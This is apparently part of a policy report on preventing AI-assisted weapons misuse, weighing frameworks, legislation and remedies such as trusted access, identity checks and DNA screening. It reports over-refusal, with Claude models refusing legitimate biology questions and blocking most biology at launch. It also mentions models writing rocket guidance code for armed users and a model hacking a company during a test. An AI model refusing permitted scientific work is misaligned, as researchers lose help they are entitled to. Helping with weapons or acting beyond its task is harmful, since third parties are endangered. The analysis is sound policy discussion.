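Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and models that might resist control. Its capability level for CBRN weapons concerns models that would help people with low or moderate resources cause severe additional harm. The framework has no capability level for drones or missiles.

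None of the three frameworks commits the company to telling a government about each person who tries to misuse a model. Google DeepMind says it aims to inform the authorities if a model reaches one of the framework's levels and poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public. That warning would be about the model, and the company could give it without knowing of any misuse. Reports about individual users depend on the companies' separate policies for referrals to the police.

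The frameworks can influence an open-weight model only before its release. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyberattacks, and concluded that even this version didn't reach the "High" level in its framework. This test was sensible because a hostile user could do the same training after downloading the model. The framework didn't call for an equivalent test of drone or missile software.

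### The White House accord

The United States has no federal law on frontier models. On 29 September 2026, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

In December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

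Anthropic and OpenAI already have safety teams, so the auditors are probably the more important part of the accord. An auditor with access to a company's misuse records could check how many weapons cases it had found and how many it had left out. But auditors would do this only if the standards covered misuse, and they would look beyond biology and cyberattacks only if the standards mentioned conventional weapons. The accord itself carries no fine, but a company that ignored it would risk its relations with the White House.

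### Three proposals in Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals from members of Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- The FRONTIER Act began in July 2026 as a bipartisan House bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that it would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with uniform national standards. A revised version from Representative Lori Trahan sets no binding federal safety standards.
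- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

For weapons misuse, FRONTIER would mainly give the federal government information. Whether the government learned about foiled attempts would depend on how the final text and the regulator defined a serious incident. If they copied California's definition, the government would still not hear about an armed group that had sought AI help with rockets but hadn't hurt anyone.

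MONITOR could make the biggest difference to open-weight models, because approval before release is the last chance to stop a dangerous model. Approval would make less difference when a closed model passes its evaluation and then helps a user who has disguised a weapons project as ordinary engineering.

The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act could be useful if they were allowed to examine misuse as well as the models themselves. The liability rule fits weapons cases less well because it seems to be aimed at a model that harms someone without being asked to, such as by hacking a company during a test. Claude wrote guidance code at the Yemeni users' request. A victim's lawyer could argue that Anthropic never intended Claude to help with rockets, but Claude would still have written the code for the users' own project.

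All three could cover conventional weapons if the regulator tested for them. The simulated drone flights show that such tests are possible. The regulator would need to decide how capable a model can be before it is too dangerous to release, but a model that writes excellent autopilot code is also useful to makers of survey drones.

None of this is close to becoming law. As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills approved in committee had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The state laws could also be challenged. In its analysis of the New York law, Davis Wright Tremaine warns that New York's and California's laws could be prime targets for the Trump administration, which has told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome.

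### China's rules and the models it exports

Unlike American federal law, China's Interim Measures for generative AI services require providers to tell the authorities when they discover someone using their service for illegal activities. Providers must also act against the user and keep records. The measures have been in force since August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Making a bomb at home is illegal in China, so a provider that caught a user trying to do so would have to report it even if nobody was hurt.

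The rule wouldn't help much with the kind of cases Anthropic disclosed, because a researcher who designs weapons for the Chinese army is probably acting lawfully. The measures also don't cover models that people download and run themselves, or services that a company offers only abroad. The gap for services abroad may matter because Boko Haram's fighters reportedly used Chinese chatbots from Nigeria.

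China has also addressed conventional weapons more explicitly than the American states have. A national standards committee published version 2.0 of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025, under the guidance of the internet regulator. The framework warns that extremists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It isn't binding and doesn't set a capability threshold like Anthropic's, but it shows that a government can easily list missiles alongside CBRN weapons.

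Foreign laws may not cover many Chinese open-weight models because training them took less computing than the laws' thresholds. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, activates about 37 billion parameters per token (a piece of text) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the EU's. Newer models such as Kimi K3 are probably larger, but Chinese developers don't always publish the figures needed to tell. Better training methods also let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold will exclude increasingly capable models over time.

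The European Union can designate a smaller model as having systemic risk if it is capable enough, and its rules apply to foreign developers that offer models in the EU. It could therefore fine Moonshot or restrict K3 in Europe, but it could not recall existing copies.

China's economic planning agency announced in November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Their effect on armed groups abroad will depend mainly on whether the standards apply before a company publishes a model's weights. If the rules start only when a company opens a chatbot to the Chinese public, a group in Yemen or Nigeria could still download the same model and run it without the chatbot's safeguards.

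## Which remedies are proposed, and what speaks against each?

Anthropic wants developers to base access partly on who the user is, because no filter can reliably separate drug design from poison design. Under this approach, called trusted access, a developer checks a user's identity and institution before offering its most sensitive capabilities, and everyone else gets a weaker or more restricted model.

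### Trusted access at Anthropic and OpenAI

In August 2026 Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free and discounted subscriptions. Only the head of a research group at a university or nonprofit institute could register. Biologists and chemists could join but could use only Opus-class models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. The company was also building a programme with the US government to give life scientists access to its stronger Mythos models, and had enrolled the first participants.

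Biologists can now apply for access through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The programme also covers Opus and Sonnet models, with safeguards that allow more biology. Including Opus makes sense, because a scheme limited to Mythos would have left out a model with almost the same ability. In a test of designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 percent and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6 percent with its safeguards off.

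Projects likely to trigger Anthropic's biology classifiers may also be eligible for exemptions, according to the company's *Rare disease research grants*. Applicants to Anthropic's wider science programme, which gives up to $50,000 in credits per project, must pass its biosecurity assessment.

OpenAI publishes more about who qualifies. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is an application form for organisations, with a contract attached. The person applying must have a verifiable identity, belong to the organisation and have authority to act for it. The research must fit the institution's mission. Approved uses range from vaccine development to supervised teaching.

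The contract also refers to the laboratory's internal channels for reporting misconduct, controls against rogue insiders and a named person who oversees the access. The customer must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of suspecting misuse. Researchers must apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's offering for the most advanced biology.

OpenAI and Anthropic each make the final decision themselves. OpenAI can suspend a customer "in its sole discretion" and without a refund. The US government has had some say over Anthropic's strongest models, though, since Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations only after the government approved.

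Trusted access would have made the most difference to the two toxin projects. If Anthropic had reserved molecular design for vetted users on every model, neither researcher would have got help redesigning toxins. The orthopoxvirus applicants would also have needed approval, because they used Opus 5 for virology that Anthropic already blocked on Fable 5. The avian influenza researcher used much weaker models, which a scheme for advanced capabilities would probably not cover.

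These checks give a developer more information about an institution than about its purpose, which is a serious weakness. A military institute with good biosafety, a clear mission and a competent supervisor could meet most of OpenAI's published conditions. Many of the civilian-looking laboratories in the Soviet Biopreparat programme could have met them too. The developer can reply that approval gives it a real name, a contract and someone to question if the work changes, which is far more than Anthropic had in the orthopoxvirus case.

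### Scientists in excluded countries

Trusted access is available only where the companies do business. A virologist in Shanghai can't become a customer of Anthropic or OpenAI, vetted or not, however good the laboratory's safety record. That scientist can use an open-weight model, ask a colleague abroad, or go to a reseller like the platform in the chikungunya case.

Andrew Weber, the former Pentagon official, would deny access to researchers from Russia, China and North Korea. But a ban based on country treats a vaccine group and a weapons group in the same city alike. It can also do the most harm to scientists who study a disease because people around them are catching it. Gregory Koblentz gives that reason for research as one innocent explanation for the disclosed cases.

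It is also uncomfortable for a private company to judge foreign scientists who can't see or answer the evidence. Outsiders can't easily check the company's estimate of the danger either. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of that model's chemical and biological risks, although it gave a near-final version to outside reviewers for several other risks. The post recommends that Anthropic get an independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks too.

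Governments would not necessarily make the decision more fairly, since the Commerce Department's June order shut out foreign scientists regardless of their work. An independent panel with a right of appeal would probably be better than either, but it would need to know applicants' names, which could put some applicants at risk.

### The biologists' case against over-blocking

The best-known criticism of Anthropic's biology safeguards is *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist on cremieux.xyz. It appeared in June 2026, shortly after the company took Fable 5 offline. The biologist argues that Anthropic made alarming public claims about biology without showing much competence in it. The biologist also fears that Fable's original safeguards could become the standard for every new model, which would leave people unable to ask about their own health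 or their undergraduate coursework.

The essay puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. The biologist argues that nearly all technology is dual-use, so a developer should have to show that its model's harms outweigh its benefits to an unusual degree, not just that a catastrophe is imaginable.

That is hard to check because Anthropic keeps most of its biological risk tests secret. The biologist therefore examined BioMysteryBench, a test of biological data analysis that Anthropic had released, and reported several mistakes within an hour. One question asked which human organ a dataset came from, but the genes belonged to a mouse. In another, the sample that was supposed to contain a certain bacterium matched a fungus. These errors are a good reason to let outside specialists see the secret tests, though they don't show that those tests are wrong too.

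The essay's other main argument is that more intelligence can't remove the slowest part of biology, because experiments on living things take time and discoveries depend on other technologies. Nobody could have built an MRI scanner in 1925, however much they spent on medical research, because the scanner needs liquid helium, sensitive radio electronics and fast computers. The example comes from an essay by Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI developers and sponsored the post.

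The biologist applies this argument mainly to new medicines, where it is much stronger than it is for weapons. A drug developer has to find something new and show that it is safe in patients, while someone copying a known poison has to do neither. Anthropic also argues that cheaper DNA synthesis, standard kits and widely available equipment are making materials less of an obstacle. The novice trial partly supports both positions, since bad advice and practical difficulty each held people back.

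A small test in September 2026 shows what over-blocking can look like to a working scientist. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a question about removing human genetic material from patients' samples, which makes microbes infecting the patients easier to detect. Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist at the University of Birmingham, wrote the question and graded the answers.

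| Model | Grade | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight), maximum effort | 85% | $0.05 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight), maximum effort | 85% | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 75% | $2.15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | Refused | About half the cost of DeepSeek's answer |

A test with one question and one grader is too small to rank the models, but the result suggests that a biologist whom Claude refuses can sometimes get a better answer for five cents. bede.im also found the refusals erratic, and a filter that erratic annoys scientists without giving much protection. An earlier Opus model refused to discuss the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

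Anthropic admits that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked and knew this would frustrate legitimate users. It says the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months. The August update removed most of the blocks on health and education. On a test of scientific research in November, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions, scored 75.3 percent. The safeguards therefore made little difference to that kind of work, but they still greatly restrict work in the dual-use fields that Anthropic keeps blocked.

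The critics have not quantified how much research these blocks delay, and Anthropic can't say how many attacks they prevent. The complaint about health and coursework was clearly right, and Anthropic largely conceded it. Dual-use research is harder to judge, but the case for blocking it is much stronger if real scientists can get approval quickly. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

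### Identity checks on customers and resellers

AI developers could check who their customers are, as banks have to. In June 2026 Anthropic changed its policy so that it can ask consumers to prove their identity. According to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*, the company may store, depending on the method, a scan of an official document, a photo or video, and facial measurements (a "facial geometry template") that some places treat as biometric data.

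Business customers, including those who connect their own software to Claude, are exempt from identity checks, which leaves a large gap in weapons cases. In the chikungunya and orthopoxvirus cases, the scientists reached Claude through middlemen, so even a perfect check on the account holder would have identified only the middleman.

A stricter rule would make resellers check their own customers and attach a verified identifier to each person's requests. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and to make their foreign resellers do the same. If such a rule had covered AI models, Anthropic might have known which customer wanted the orthopoxvirus application.

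Dishonest resellers would lie. Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude, and a company with that much money can also buy identities. Identity checks would be more effective against smaller operators. The developer of the virologists' platform came back using consumer subscriptions under new identities, which would have been slower and more expensive if each identity had required a face and a matching passport.

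Privacy advocates object that everyone has to hand over identity documents so that a company can catch a few people. They also worry about leaks, with good reason. In October 2025 Discord, a messaging service, disclosed that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents through an outside contractor. A similar leak could endanger a journalist or dissident who uses a model under a false name.

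Anthropic partly addresses the concern about intrusiveness by requesting documents only from users it finds suspicious. A developer could also have an outside service confirm a user's identity and pass on only the result. Either approach would be less intrusive than checking every user's passport, but a dissident who uses a VPN might look much like a weapons scientist who does.

### How long should developers keep conversations?

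Anthropic's investigation of the virologists' platform also led it to argue that developers need to keep enough data to detect misuse. It had already started keeping more data for its strongest models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reported that all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic had to be kept for 30 days. The same default applies to Mythos 5.2.

This rule would not have affected the disclosed weapons and biology cases, because their users all worked with Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. If Anthropic had applied it to those models and to its partners' services, investigators could have read at least the last month of the chikungunya scientists' questions and learned more about whether the project aimed to strengthen or weaken the virus.

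Thirty days is also short compared with a weapons project. The Russian drone team worked for about three months, so on any given day a 30-day store would have held roughly a third of its requests. Keeping everything for a year would help investigators much more, but it would also expose more data to hackers, courts and governments.

That is the main objection from privacy advocates. The consultancy Forrester warned that safety monitoring is now closely tied to possible government access. Court orders can also cover stored conversations for reasons unrelated to safety. In May 2025, a judge in The New York Times' copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order didn't affect business customers with zero data retention.

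Anthropic is developing a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores the conversations on its own systems, where Anthropic's automated monitoring checks them, so the service still counts as zero data retention. Until it is ready, some cybersecurity customers can keep their existing zero-retention arrangements for Mythos 5.2. The compromise looks promising for a hospital that wants to protect patients, but less convincing for a platform that wants to hide its customers, because the platform would be storing the evidence against it.

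### Limits on open-weight models

Identity checks and data retention can't be applied to a model once it has been downloaded, so most proposals focus on what happens before release. A developer could run a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, and keep the weights private if the results were bad enough. The MONITOR Act would let the US government make that decision. Anthropic suggests more generally that military uses of AI may affect how developers train, safeguard and release models.

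Among the disclosed cases, a limit on releasing open-weight models could have helped most with the Chinese electronic warfare software, because the second model behind it was presumably open-weight. But an American limit would not have stopped a Chinese company from releasing that model. The anonymous biologist argues that, because of Chinese models, regulation would delay access to the most advanced capabilities by less than a year.

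Defenders of open models also argue that restrictions would deprive the public of benefits. A hospital can run such a model without sending patients' records to anyone. Independent researchers can study how it works, and scientists in excluded countries can use it legally. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on technology policy, concluded that the evidence didn't justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

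The 2024 conclusion needs new evidence to support it because models have improved a lot since then. Anthropic's drone tests provide some. A delay of several months could also be worth having, but only if governments used the time to improve defences.

A narrower approach would put duties on the companies that host open-weight models. bede.im used all four open-weight models through OpenRouter, a commercial service, for a few dollars. Hosts could run classifiers and close accounts, as Anthropic does, while the weights remained available to everyone. A state laboratory with its own machines would not be subject to these controls, but a small armed group might be.

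### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

Developers could instead try to keep the most dangerous material out of a model's training data. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute removed text related to biological threats from the training data of a fairly small model. The model performed much worse on that subject but about as well as before on unrelated tasks. Its performance on the subject stayed low even after further training on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than it takes to undo most safeguards that developers add after the initial training.

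This makes data filtering one of the few protections that could survive the release of a model's weights. However, the filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. The scientists in Anthropic's five cases had their own papers, data and training, so filtering would probably have changed little for them. It would be more useful against the people who asked ChatGPT for poison recipes.

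Specialised biological models raise a similar problem. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, an open model that reads and writes DNA. Other researchers later restored part of the missing ability by training the model further on such viruses. For that reason, biosecurity researchers proposed controlling the data itself in a February 2026 article in *Science*. They would sort biological data into levels of risk, much as laboratories sort pathogens, and restrict only the most dangerous data.

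Biologists can object that leaving data out of a model's training is the form of over-blocking that is hardest to undo. A company can switch off a classifier for a vetted vaccine group, but it would have to train a second model to supply the missing knowledge. Open data also helped scientists respond quickly to COVID-19. The proposal in *Science* answers part of this objection by leaving most data public, but someone would still have to decide who may see the rest. Like trusted access, that could exclude legitimate scientists.

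### Screening orders for DNA

Many biosecurity specialists want a law that makes every company selling DNA to order screen every customer, by comparing each order with a list of dangerous sequences and checking who is buying. A chatbot's plan for an organism or toxin is harmless until somebody makes the organism or toxin, and biologists often order the DNA they need from these companies. In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to use only suppliers that screen. President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules in May 2025.

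Screening works whichever AI model the buyer used, including one on a private computer. But it would have done little in the disclosed virus cases. The influenza group probably had samples already, and a recognised research institute would normally pass a customer check. Screening might have raised questions about altered chikungunya genes or redesigned toxins if the scientists had ordered the DNA from a company that screens. It is better suited to stopping amateurs who have no samples and no institution.

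The present system also fails to stop some dangerous orders. In a test published in 2024, Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Updating the screening software can help. Microsoft researchers and their colleagues showed in 2025 that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening programs often missed them. After updates, the programs caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work.

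RAND, an American research organisation, has proposed recording where a design came from, according to the newsletter *Six Things* (2026). AI design tools would sign each step with a cryptographic key and add it to a log that nobody could change without detection, so a DNA supplier could check how a customer produced a sequence. The toxin researcher who kept the progress reports vague would have had to explain a more detailed record.

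The technology already exists in other fields, but no organisation is ready to run the shared system, many institutions couldn't review the records, and the work would burden some researchers more than others. A weapons scientist could also use a tool that doesn't sign anything. If suppliers refused all unsigned orders, a small laboratory with old software couldn't buy from them either.

### What remains for conventional weapons

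Most of these remedies were designed with biology in mind, and several can't help with a rocket at all.

| Remedy | Does it cover conventional weapons? | Disclosed case it might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted access for biology | No | None |
| Identity checks | Yes | The Russian drone team and the Moscow procurement manager |
| Minimum data retention | Yes, if it includes ordinary models | None clearly, since Anthropic could already see much of the work |
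| Limits on open-weight models | Only if developers test for weapons software | The Chinese electronic warfare software |
| Controls on biological training data | No | None |
| DNA screening | No | None |

Identity checks look like the most useful remedy, but a developer would mainly learn from them who a user is. The Russian drone team used most of its accounts for ordinary freelance programming and might have passed a check if its members had lived in a country that Anthropic serves. Investigators would still have had to notice the combat footage and the strike point in Ukraine.

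Anthropic already vets biologists and cybersecurity teams, so it could create a third programme for engineers who write guidance software. It would be hard to decide what to reserve for them, because steering a drone draws on the same programming and mathematics as thousands of civilian products, whereas designing a toxin is a specialised task. If Anthropic withheld that ability from everyone without an approved employer, it would shut out hobbyists, students and small robotics companies. Anthropic has so far chosen classifiers that try to block weapons work while allowing other work.

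The closest equivalent to DNA screening is a check on physical parts, in which sellers of sensors, motors and navigation equipment ask who the final customer is. Export controls already require this for many sensitive goods. The check would apply whether a buyer's software came from Claude, an open-weight model or a human programmer. To get around such controls, the Moscow procurement manager looked for middlemen in mainland China and Hong Kong, so a check that stops at the first buyer would not be enough. Cheap parts are even harder to control. The Yemeni group's rocket, for example, used the kind of computer found in a phone.
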